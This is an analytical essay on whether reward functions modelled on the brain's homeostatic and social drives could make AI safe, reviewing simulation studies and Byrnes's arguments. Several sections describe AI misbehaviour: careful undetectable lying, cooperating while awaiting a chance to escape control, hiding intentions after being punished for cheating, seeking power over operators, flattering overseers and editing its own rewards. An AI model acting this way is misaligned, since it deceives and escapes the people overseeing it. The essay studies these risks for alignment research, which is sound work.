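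Human judges would watch how the AIs treated each other and inspect their thoughts, but the AIs would never receive the scores. In the final test, the winner of a simulated world would have to choose between two options:

- keep permanent power at the expense of everyone else
- give up its own life to bring the others back and empower them permanently.

Cannell would let the losers choose which winner's world to live in, as another measure of how well the winners had treated them.

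The plan has an advantage over raising a single AI in a family. Developers could repeat a childhood many times, changing one thing at a time and discarding the designs that turned out badly, which would be unethical with children.

But the AIs would grow up mainly with other AIs. If they generalise as rats do, they might sacrifice themselves for their companions and feel nothing for the humans outside. Cannell wants them to care about other agents in general, including humans, but developers can't tell whether they do from a test among companions. Developers could add simulated humans, or let some real people take part, which Cannell considers possibly useful but risky.

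The simulation also has to end, and an AI that had grown up in a village with magic would then discover computers, billions of strangers and the fact that its creators had deceived it about almost everything. Cannell hides the truth so that the AIs won't behave well just to pass a test. He even worries that they might invent religions with a final judgement and then behave well only for a reward in the afterlife. But an AI working in the real world will often know that people are judging it, so its behaviour in the simulation might not carry over.

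Simulated childhoods may therefore be more useful as experiments than as a way to raise an AI for release. Researchers could repeat the rat-fostering study with AIs that had identical rewards, raising some among simulated humans and others among AIs, and test which strangers they helped. If the two groups' choices differed as much as the rats' did, developers would know they had to get the upbringing right as well as the reward function.

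## What happens when artificial agents are given animal-like drives?

Nobody has built an AI with a copy of the human steering subsystem. In the closest experiments, researchers give simple software agents one or two drives, such as keeping their energy steady, and see what the agents learn to do. Some of these agents help each other, but it is less clear whether they would stop when they should.

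### Reward as a return to the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the idea of a homeostatic drive into a formula. An agent's drive, D, is the distance between the state of its body and a set point, and its reward is the amount by which an event reduces that distance:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

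Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 10. If its energy is 4, its drive is 6. Food that raises its energy to 6 reduces the drive to 4, so the agent receives a reward of 2. If its energy is already 10, the same food raises it to 12, and the agent receives a reward of −2.

In this simple version, moving from 4 to 6 earns as much reward as moving from 8 to 10, although real animals value food more when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by making the drive grow faster than the distance. For example, if the drive is the square of the distance, moving from 4 to 6 earns 36 − 16 = 20, and moving from 8 to 10 earns only 4.

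They proved that an agent maximising this reward also minimises its deviations from the set point over time, provided it discounts future rewards. Suppose the agent lets its energy fall from 10 to 4 and restores it one step later. It loses 6 units of reward and then gains 6. Without discounting, the two cancel out, so the agent has no reason to avoid going hungry. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain is worth only 5.4, so the agent loses 0.6 overall.

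An agent with this reward can also learn to counteract a disturbance before it happens. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but if a cue comes before each injection, the animal learns to counteract the drop. In one experiment, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters then gave the cue without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because preventing a deviation avoids a punishment.

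### Agents that share food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked when an agent with a homeostatic drive would feed another. Their simplest world imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner, which can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it.

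In some versions, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They also varied whether the agent could observe its partner's energy.

| Observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive added to its own | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely shared |
| Yes | No | Rarely shared |
| No | Yes | Shared often, whether or not the partner needed food |
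| Yes | Yes | Shared more selectively, when the partner's energy was low |

An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If an agent with high energy passes food to a partner with low energy, the partner's drive falls by about 2.94 and the agent's combined drive falls by half of that, 1.47. Skipping a meal gives the agent a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only with the coupling, because without it the agent would risk hunger and gain nothing.

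Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds, including one where agents carried food to partners too weak to move. They also tested agents that had to infer a partner's energy from its expression. Each agent learned how its own expressions related to its energy, then assumed that its partner's expressions worked the same way. This worked because the researchers had given both agents identical expressions. An AI couldn't learn to read human faces this way unless it expressed its own states much as people do.

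*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests that care can emerge when an agent's homeostatic self includes others. But the researchers included the partner's need in the agent's reward, so it isn't surprising that the agent learned to meet it. Their environments also reset if either agent went hungry for too long, which could have given even a selfish agent an indirect reason to keep its partner alive.

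*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) removed this complication by letting the agent continue after its partner died. The agent planned ahead using fixed rules instead of learning. In one task, it had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. The agent delivered the food when the coupling was on, but kept the food for itself when Sanyal switched the coupling off or fed it incorrect information about the partner's energy.

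The coupling didn't always produce help. When living and moving used little energy, a coupling strength of 0.25 was enough, but when they used more, even a strength of 1 didn't produce a rescue in the time available. Sanyal also acknowledges that the partner's state could affect the agent's choices only through the coupling. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent needs such a coupling to be helpful. A more sophisticated agent might help because it expects a favour in return.

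A coupled agent is rewarded when its partner's drive falls, and in these worlds it can lower that drive only by providing food. Other worlds might offer harmful ways to earn reward. For example, if a partner's drive is 6 and the coupling is 0.5, the partner adds 3 to the agent's drive. If a dead partner no longer counted, its death would earn the agent a reward of 3.

### Keeping a caregiver's values

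Coupling builds concern for others into the reward from the start, whereas the agent in *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) learns what to value from a caregiver. The agent moves around a small grid with obstacles. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. A three-step trip to the square therefore yields a net reward of 0.265 while the caregiver is present and −0.135 after the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square after the caregiver left.

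Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, these predictions replaced the missing rewards, and the agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. This is a simple version of how a songbird learns to judge its own singing. It suggests how an AI's upbringing could have a lasting effect, although the researchers programmed the switch to internal rewards themselves.

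The learned reward also worked in new situations. Agents that had grown up with one obstacle kept learning in grids with five, and did about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent only when a second agent reached its goal, which required the first agent to move a boulder out of the way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

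Generalisation failed when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward network on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent reached the green square less and less often while its internal reward rose. It had found loops that its inaccurate reward network scored highly. Judged by internal reward alone, such an agent would seem to be improving, so developers would need an independent way to check what it had learned.

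More data fixed the problem in this small grid, but it wouldn't fix ambiguous teaching. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the agent as soon as it moves the boulder. The agent could then learn to value moving boulders instead of helping.

### Learning altruism from different groups

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards from people instead of designing them. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. Each participant earned points by making onion soup and could give onions to another player, who had to walk further to get them. The other player was secretly a computer program that signalled for help.

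In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The variation within each group was larger than this difference. Participants who received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first, while those who received none hardly changed.

Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group, then gave these functions to AI agents. The function inferred from Latino participants gave more weight to the other player having an onion. It also favoured sharing more strongly in six kitchens with new layouts.

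The researchers then tried a different task, in which an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent whose rewards came from Latino participants donated more. But the researchers had told the agents that money in this task corresponded to onions in the game, so the agents didn't have to recognise that connection themselves, which is much of what it means to apply a value in a new situation.

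It is also unclear what the inferred rewards represent. Participants may have shared because they wanted the other player to do well, because the game seemed unfair, or because they wanted the requests for help to stop. An AI with the last motive could satisfy it equally well by muting the requests. The kitchens and the donation task can't distinguish these motives.

### Would a satiable agent stop at enough?

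A satiable agent, unlike a paperclip maximiser, is supposed to stop seeking more once it has enough, and this is true of what it consumes. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent at its set point loses reward by eating more, provided it knows how the food will affect its internal state. They suggest that animals judge this effect partly by taste, which would explain why very palatable food can make them overeat.

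An agent can keep gathering food even after it stops eating. Suppose it has 10 units of energy and will lose 6 if its supplies run out. It can build stores of food, each with an independent 50% chance of failing.

| Stores | Chance that all fail | Expected loss | Gain from adding the last store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.006 |

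Every additional store makes the agent slightly safer. If adding stores has no downside, it will always have a reason to add more, even though it never wants its energy to exceed 10. The same applies to a machine that wants exactly 1,000 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to build better instruments and count again.

The effort needed to add stores can limit this behaviour. If each store takes 0.1 units of effort, the agent stops at five, because a sixth would bring a benefit of only 0.094. Even if each store took a thousandth of that effort, the agent would stop at 15. Discounting future outcomes also limits accumulation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a shortage 50 steps away has only about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. A satiable agent might therefore accumulate fairly little if its risks are independent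 and it discounts the distant future heavily.

An AI that makes long-term plans would have to care about the distant future, though, and many of its risks wouldn't be independent. If its operators could cut it off from all its stores at once, building another store would be useless, but gaining control over the operators would make its supply more secure. A set point limits how much of one thing the agent wants without limiting how much power it might seek to make sure of getting it.

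Developers could tell the agent to stop once the risk of a shortage was below 1%, which would take seven stores in the example. But this would be an extra rule, since the homeostatic reward always favours a lower risk. Yoshida and Man's agents show a mild version of the problem, as those that couldn't see whether their partners were hungry fed them too much, although the partners' need was limited.

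### Set points in language models

Tests on language models differ because researchers usually describe a drive to the models in words instead of training them on it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep quantities near a target while random events pushed them up or down. After each of 100 steps, the models received a reward that fell when a quantity was too low or too high.

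Both models could mostly manage one quantity, but when given two, they often let one grow far beyond its target. In one run with GPT-4o mini, a quantity was 287 above its target by step 28. The model then began to increase its consumption by 5 at almost every step, and the quantity finished 10,978 above the target. In another run, the model did well for about 40 steps before one quantity began to climb. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or falling back on maximising a single objective.

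These failures show that telling a model to stop once it has enough may not work, but they don't show that an agent trained with homeostatic rewards would fail in the same way. Both models were also small, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

Models also behave differently when their own supplies run low. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a simulated world where agents died if they ran out of energy, but did not tell them to survive. When food was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near it, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In trials with two agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent 83.3% of the time, and the two Claude models never did. Calling the situation a game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. The figures appear to come from only six trials per condition, and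 the large effect of wording suggests that the models may have been following familiar stories about survival rather than acting on a stable drive.

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), language-model agents were told how much of a common resource they needed and then requested a share. GPT-4.1 Mini still asked for more than it needed when requests had no limit, averaging 0.64 on a measure of overclaiming. That average was zero when the agents could see a cap and had a rule to request only what they needed.

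### What small worlds leave out

Small simulated worlds help researchers isolate causes. Sanyal could switch off one connection and see the helping disappear, which nobody could do so cleanly in a person. Researchers can also find obvious flaws in a reward with little effort. But, as with the virtual zebrafish, a reward that produces the right behaviour in a simulation may not be the one that produces it in an animal.

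Good behaviour in a small world is only weak evidence that a capable AI would behave well, mainly because the agents have so few ways to misbehave. Yoshida and Man's simplest agent could only eat or share. It couldn't hoard food, fake its partner's expression or alter the circuit that linked the two agents' drives. A capable AI might find ways to do all of these, as well as things its designers hadn't considered.

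It is also hard to predict from these failures how more capable agents would behave. A more capable, better-trained agent might avoid the loops that trapped Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, or it might find subtler errors in its learned reward and exploit them more effectively. Researchers could test this by training increasingly capable coupled agents that have storage, control over their partners' food and a way to tamper with the signals between them. If the agents shared food when weak but took control of the supply when strong, the drive that led them to share would not be enough to make them safe.

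## Would objectives taken from the brain be safe?

Even if researchers recovered the human reward function exactly, an AI that learned from it much as people do might still be dangerous, because torturers, addicts and dictators have human reward functions too. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make the AI safer. Mineault and colleagues quote Descartes's remark that "the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices" as well as the greatest virtues.

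In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that making AIs human-like is still worth trying. If people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably are too, and if people aren't, the future will go badly whatever developers do. But this is an argument for copying people at their best, so he wants to edit the rewards first to leave out drives such as bloodlust and status-seeking.

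### Removing one drive at a time

A drive is easiest to edit out when it has its own circuit. Byrnes thinks the desire to be feared does, so developers might be able to leave it out without affecting much else. He traces cruelty and the desire for admiration to the circuit that produces compassion, so they would be harder to remove without affecting compassion too.

In that circuit, another person's misery feels bad if the person is a friend and good if they are an enemy. Developers could fix the setting permanently at "friend" so that the AI never enjoyed anyone's suffering, though it could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But in *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes worries about leaving out any major emotion, because the circuit works by briefly simulating what someone else feels. An AI that had never felt spite might be unable to simulate it. He suspects that AIs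 may need some spite, at a very low level or only during training.

Enmity may also explain why people punish those who break norms. Byrnes imagines two sisters whose parents have to choose one dinner for both. Alice wants pizza, but Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain shifts towards treating Beth as an enemy, and Alice gets angry. People learn from such conflicts that others get angry about things they oppose, so someone who wants to impress an honest friend can get angry at a liar. If Byrnes is right, an AI without the enemy setting might follow norms but have little urge to enforce them, which some developers would probably prefer.

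The desire for admiration is the hardest case. Byrnes thinks that approval reward, the pleasure of being liked, makes people helpful and honest. It also leads them to flatter others, hide mistakes and compete for credit. Suppose Tom shows Maya his business plan, and she gets a reward if he is pleased with her. She can earn it by pointing out the plan's flaws if Tom values candour and can recognise flattery, but if he can't, she can earn it by calling the plan brilliant. Removing the reward would stop the flattery but also remove one of her reasons to help.

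| What developers want to remove | Where Byrnes thinks it comes from | What they might lose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to be feared | A separate drive | Perhaps nothing important |
| Pleasure in an enemy's suffering | The compassion circuit, set to "enemy" | Accurate empathy and anger at rule-breakers |
| Desire for admiration | The compassion circuit, when the other person is thinking about oneself | Honesty, helpfulness and pride in following norms |

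Drives also restrain one another. For example, approval reward stops a sympathetic person from secretly drugging an unhappy friend. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with only sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

All of this assumes a circuit that nobody has found. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, which weakens all the circuit's rewards but leaves drives such as hunger at normal strength. Even if he is right, this wouldn't show whether developers could weaken one social reward while keeping another. Experimenters could learn more by silencing candidate groups of cells one at a time in animals and checking which other social behaviours changed.

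### Rewarding honesty without producing it

A well-edited reward function still doesn't determine what an AI will want. In Turner and Pope's shard theory, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, so it shapes a learner's goals without necessarily becoming one of them. For example, someone who enjoys cake usually wants cake rather than a signal in her hypothalamus. This is mildly reassuring, because an AI might not pursue its own reward. But developers also can't infer the AI's goals from its reward function, just as no one could tell from the boat-race agents' scores how they were driving.

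Byrnes is particularly pessimistic about rewards that depend only on an AI's visible behaviour or its effects on the world. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he develops his example of an AI that developers punish for lying. Suppose a successful lie is worth 2 to the AI, and it loses 10 if someone detects the lie.

| | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
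| Clumsy lie | 50% | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Careful lie | 1% | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |

The AI does best by telling careful lies and avoiding clumsy ones. Raising the penalty to 100 doesn't change this, because a careful lie is still worth 1 on average.

Developers could set traps by offering the AI fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to guards who repeatedly catch and punish a prisoner for trying to escape. If the guards later die in a riot and the front door is open, the prisoner will leave, because he has learned which escapes fail but still dislikes prison.

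Another hope is that "don't lie" is simpler to learn than "don't lie unless nobody will find out." Byrnes replies that game-playing programs can already learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue, so an AI capable of running a company could surely learn an exception for undetectable lies.

He concludes that a powerful AI trained this way would cooperate while looking for a chance to escape human control. He admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward. But Landymore reports a similar case on a smaller scale in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*, where punishing a model for cheating made it better at hiding its intentions.

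The brain may have a partial solution. On Byrnes's account, human social rewards respond to thoughts as well as actions, so someone can feel ashamed of a lie before telling it. If the AI in the example lost 3 points of reward whenever it thought about deceiving someone, even a careful lie would be worth −1.1. This is one of the best reasons to study the brain's rewards, since most rewards in AI research respond only to what the AI does.

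But the AI could learn to avoid this penalty too. If it came to think of a lie as "tact", the detector might not respond, and the lie would be worth 1.9 again. People often make excuses like this. Nor is a reward safe just because it responds to thoughts. Curiosity also rewards something inside the learner, and Byrnes thinks that adding it to an AI makes the AI harder to align.

Addiction is a related problem, because a drug can trigger a reward without providing whatever the reward evolved to promote. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares AI systems that exploit loopholes in their rewards to people who pursue a measure of success until it stops measuring anything valuable. An AI with access to its own code could go further than an addict can. Byrnes points out in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that an AI that wanted reward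 for its own sake would try to make its reward infinite, while making sure it kept wanting reward.

### Kindness and power

Human social drives might not restrain an AI far more capable than any human. People mostly live among others who can catch and punish them, and such an AI would not. Byrnes went back and forth on this problem for a long time, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents his thoughts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

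The pessimist's first example is the desire for prestige. A superintelligent AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they adored it even more. The pessimist's other example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes feels tempted to be dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody could detect, so it wouldn't picture itself getting caught.

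The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues when no one is watching. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them. This pride depends on what a person is doing now, so an AI couldn't get more of it by taking over the world. Shame can also persist when there is no danger of exposure. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares it to the anxiety of someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, who stays anxious for a while despite knowing that the spider can't get out.

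But it might go away eventually. The pessimist observes that people often become unstable or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, perhaps because pride and shame need occasional reinforcement from real approval and disapproval. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble, though he is only one example and, as Byrnes says, never had absolute power. The optimist also hopes that engineers could find and adjust whatever makes the reinforcement necessary, but the pessimist doubts they could.

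Approval reward may even contribute to the corrupting effect of power. Powerful people can choose their company, and they may choose flatterers because flattery is pleasant. Their subordinates also become more flattering, because people especially want approval from those they consider important. A powerful AI could also choose its audience, which might be other AIs. One reader of Byrnes's work pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and an AI might come to regard human opinions in the same way.

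The way institutions work is better evidence for the optimist. Soldiers could collude to seize whatever they wanted, and judges and tax officials could do the same on a smaller scale. Byrnes thinks they mostly don't because about 99% of people want to follow norms and punish those who break them, so the honest majority can deal with the rest. This suggests that people restrain themselves not only because they fear punishment. But this may not carry over to AI, because if millions of copies of one AI shared a flaw, there might be no honest majority to stop them.

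*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the effect of power mathematically. In the model, AI systems sometimes suffer shocks, and people help to restore those that behave in ways that benefit humans. If people offer no other reward, natural selection stops favouring such behaviour once

h(AI) / h(human) ≥ p / ((1 − p)c)

where h(AI) is the AI's ability to restore itself, h(human) is people's ability to restore it, p is the chance of a shock, and c is the cost to the AI of behaving well. If p is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.22. The AI would need to be only about a fifth as good as people at restoring itself. Further rewards from people can make good behaviour worthwhile again if they cover its cost.

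The model describes which AI systems spread, not how any one of them behaves. An AI with social drives fixed in its code could remain kind after it stopped needing people. But if developers or AIs kept producing new versions, those without the drives might gradually replace the rest, because the drives would be a disadvantage.

An AI's other goals could outweigh even sincere pride. Suppose an AI's pride in being honest is worth 5 to it. It will turn down a lie that would bring it 2, but not one that would bring it 500, and a more powerful AI will have more opportunities to gain that much by lying. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, report a similar effect in a model of agents that have to complete tasks while following rules of conduct. As the stakes rose, an agent with a fixed linear policy increasingly favoured completing the task, even where humans never rewarded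 this.

Byrnes has a tentative proposal for making an AI's pride more robust. Someone might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the popular children at school are proud of it too, or because they love the films, whatever anyone thinks. He would like an AI to care about the truth in the second way, so that its honesty depends less on an audience. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and he has strong concerns that approval reward wouldn't work in a powerful AI, though no proof that it couldn't.

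### Wanting to stop wanting something

Suppose a woman craves sweets and wishes she didn't. Her brain rewards her for eating them, so an AI that copied this reward would seek sweets for itself or for her. She would rather it helped her lose the craving. Her drive conflicts with the values she endorses on reflection, and an objective copied from the drive alone would omit those values.

Byrnes replies that her wish to stop also has a reward behind it. In *Social drives 2*, he imagines someone who enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire people who love the outdoors and make fun of bookworms, she will probably see walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, she will see it the other way round. He thinks this happens because people's thoughts about themselves are closely linked to imagining how they look to others, which triggers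 approval reward. People may do this thousands of times a day.

If he is right, a complete copy of human rewards would include the main source of people's endorsed values as well as their cravings. An AI without approval reward would be much less likely to have this kind of inner conflict. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep that goal, because otherwise it might give up before it found the cure.

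One problem with this reply is that it makes a person's endorsed values depend largely on whom she admires. Byrnes says the norms people follow can include ruthlessness as well as honesty. An AI that admired ruthless people might reflect carefully and decide that its sympathy was a weakness. Many philosophers would also object that what we would endorse on reflection should depend on good reasons, not on what impresses our friends. Byrnes claims only that approval is the main source of these values, not that it makes them right.

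Reflection could also change an AI much more than it changes a person. The woman can hide the sweets but can't delete her craving, whereas an AI might be able to delete any drive it disapproved of, including the ones its developers had worked hardest to install. Developers would therefore have to predict which drives would survive the AI's reflection. They couldn't do that from a list of its rewards, because they would also need to know whom it would come to admire, which depends partly on its upbringing.

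### The risks of publishing

Research on the brain's objectives could also help people build powerful AI sooner. If, as Marblestone says in Asterisk, training signals are the underexplored ingredient of AI, then discovering the brain's signals may make AI more capable before anyone can make it safe. The risk seems greatest for the losses that train the cortex. A loss that lets a network learn to see from a few hundred hours of a child's experience would be useful to any developer, including those who don't care about safety.

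Byrnes thinks research on social drives is less risky to publish, because knowing how the brain learns would help people build more capable AI, while knowing what it rewards mostly wouldn't. Curiosity is an exception, because it probably helps an agent learn. But some sociopaths largely lack normal social drives and are still intelligent and socially skilled. They can learn to manipulate people much as a mechanic learns to work on an engine. Adding social drives to an AI should therefore affect its goals more than its capabilities.

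This argument is reasonable, but Byrnes's own account of approval reward may complicate it. He thinks a teenager who plans to become a doctor keeps studying largely because she feels proud of her plan now. If so, social rewards help people carry out long projects, which is a valuable ability. Byrnes replies that people need this help because they are poor at pursuing distant goals by reasoning alone, and he doesn't expect advanced AI to share this weakness. He also accepts that researchers may not be able to explain some social drives without revealing how the brain learns, and he would probably keep those details to himself.

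Another danger is that someone might use the research before it is finished. Unlike an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, an AI with a rough copy of human social drives would care about people's feelings, and a mistake could make it care in the wrong way. For example, if a bug reversed the setting for friends and enemies, the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and miserable, which could be worse than extinction.

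Byrnes has considered this danger and still expects publishing the research to reduce the risk of such outcomes, though he thinks reasonable people can disagree. He doubts that future AIs will have random goals. He expects programmers to give them motives with some vague, distorted connection to human values, whether or not anyone understands how those values work. In that case, understanding them better would give programmers more control. His argument is weaker if programmers would otherwise have built something with no connection to human feelings, because the research might lead them to attempt a crude copy of those feelings.

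### Borrowing ideas and testing rewards

Developers can benefit from this research without installing human drives in AI. Byrnes calls human social instincts a "jumping-off point" and warns against copying them slavishly.

One use is to borrow a design idea from the brain, such as a reward that responds to what an AI is thinking. Researchers would need to understand the human mechanism well enough to build something similar, though not in every detail. They would also need to detect the relevant thoughts inside an AI reliably and stop it from learning to disguise them. The idea might work even if the theory of the brain that inspired it was wrong. But developers would have to show that it worked in AI, because human behaviour would no longer be much evidence that the new design was safe.

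Another use is to test rewards that engineers have designed, by checking for the ways in which human rewards go wrong. Researchers could train agents on a proposed reward and then:

- give them a chance to tell a lie that nobody seems able to detect
- let them escape someone's distress either by helping or by looking away
- gradually give them control over the people who reward them
- let them edit their own rewards and see which ones they keep.

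For these tests, researchers would need a good account of when and why human kindness fails, along with agents clever enough to find the loopholes but too weak to do serious harm. They wouldn't need to recover the human reward function. They would also need to examine the agents' motives, since an agent that suspected it was being tested might behave well only until the test was over.

A failed test would be more informative than a passed one. If an agent flattered its overseers as soon as they stopped checking its work, developers would know not to use that reward in anything more powerful. But if it behaved well, they would still not know how an agent more capable than any they had tested would behave with the same reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds that it would be worth knowing if no reward function can make an AI care about people. Repeated failures across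 many different designs would be some evidence that none can.

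## Does the proposal fit the AI now being built, and could the neuroscience come in time?

Byrnes's plan needs an AI with a place in its code for a reward function. Today's leading systems are language models, which learn from several objectives in turn, and it isn't obvious where a human drive would go.

### Where language models get their objectives

A language model first learns to predict text. If it gives the next word in the text a probability of p, its loss is −log p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. To predict human writing well, the model has to learn a great deal about what people know, how they comfort each other and how they lie.

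Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources:

- Programs check answers that are clearly right or wrong. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone gave the example of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a mathematical proof.
- People choose the better of two answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward.
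- Another language model scores answers against written principles, such as the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave.

One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that learning to predict text gives a model a wide range of possible behaviour, and that reinforcement learning selects from it. If so, a model's kindness comes largely from text written by people with human drives, although the model has none of the brain circuits behind those drives.

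### Where a human drive could fit

The reinforcement learning stage already uses a reward, so developers could add a human-like one. They could reward a model whenever its user seems to feel better, as a crude version of sympathy reward. But Byrnes's circuit uses cues from faces, voices and the state of one's own body, and a model answering a typed question has none of these. Thirst and the need for soft touch have no obvious place in such a model.

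Much of the brain's machinery may also be unnecessary in AI. The brain needs thought assessors because genes can't refer to learned concepts such as respect. Developers can write the concept down, and a model trained on text about respect will recognise it. But developers still have to make respect one of the goals of the model they are training.

The order of learning is different too. A child's rewards direct her attention from birth, so they influence which concepts she learns. A language model has learned most of its concepts before it receives its first reward. Human drives added at that point would probably act mostly on concepts the model had already learned from text.

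Marblestone described another way in, which he thinks he first saw in a blog post by the writer Gwern. A network that learns to label pictures of cats could also learn to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same pictures:

total loss = error in the label + λ × error in the predicted brain activity

Here λ sets how much the brain data counts. Training on this data might lead the network to represent cats more as people do, and so make fewer strange mistakes. Developers wouldn't have to work out the brain's own objective first, but they would need huge numbers of brain recordings, which are much harder to collect than labels. The method would also make the network's perception more human-like, rather than its motives.

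### Will the most capable AI be more like a brain?

Byrnes and the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver expect the field to return to agents that learn continually from an explicit reward function. Byrnes points out that the human brain works this way. He also thinks companies have an enormous incentive to build such agents, because they would hire unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour if they could.

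Byrnes doesn't expect the methods that make language models behave well to work on these agents. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he attributes the models' abilities overwhelmingly to imitation. If someone asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to remove the memory leaks from a file, it usually won't delete everything in the file, although that would technically work. Byrnes thinks this is because the model imitates people, who wouldn't do that either. An agent that learned mainly from reward wouldn't have this habit, and would treat deleting everything as a clever solution like any other.

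Marblestone is less sure that language models will fall short. He told Patel that he was making no strong claim that they would, only that they seem "weirdly different" from the brain. He concedes in Asterisk that if large enough language models are sufficient for general intelligence, we can't learn much about AI safety from Byrnes's theory.

That has become more likely since Byrnes wrote it, because his case rested partly on the limits of earlier models, and many of those limits have gone. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The equivalent figure in March 2025 was about an hour. In the interview, Marblestone wouldn't predict whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. By November 2026, mathematicians had a proof, found with AI.

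The question isn't settled, though. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that two leading models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Better models may close this gap, or closing it may take a different kind of AI.

The two kinds of AI are also becoming harder to tell apart, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning to make language models capable. As more of a model's ability comes from reward, its training to imitate people does less to stop it from exploiting loopholes in the reward function. Byrnes could therefore be right about the danger even if he is wrong about the architecture. In that case, developers of language models would need better reward functions, but studying the hypothalamus wouldn't necessarily provide them.

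### Values from text

Written principles are the main alternative to the brain as a source of objectives, and the evidence on how well they work is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

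It is encouraging that the model applied what it had learned as an adviser when it faced dilemmas itself. But Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Developers can't yet count on getting the better kind.

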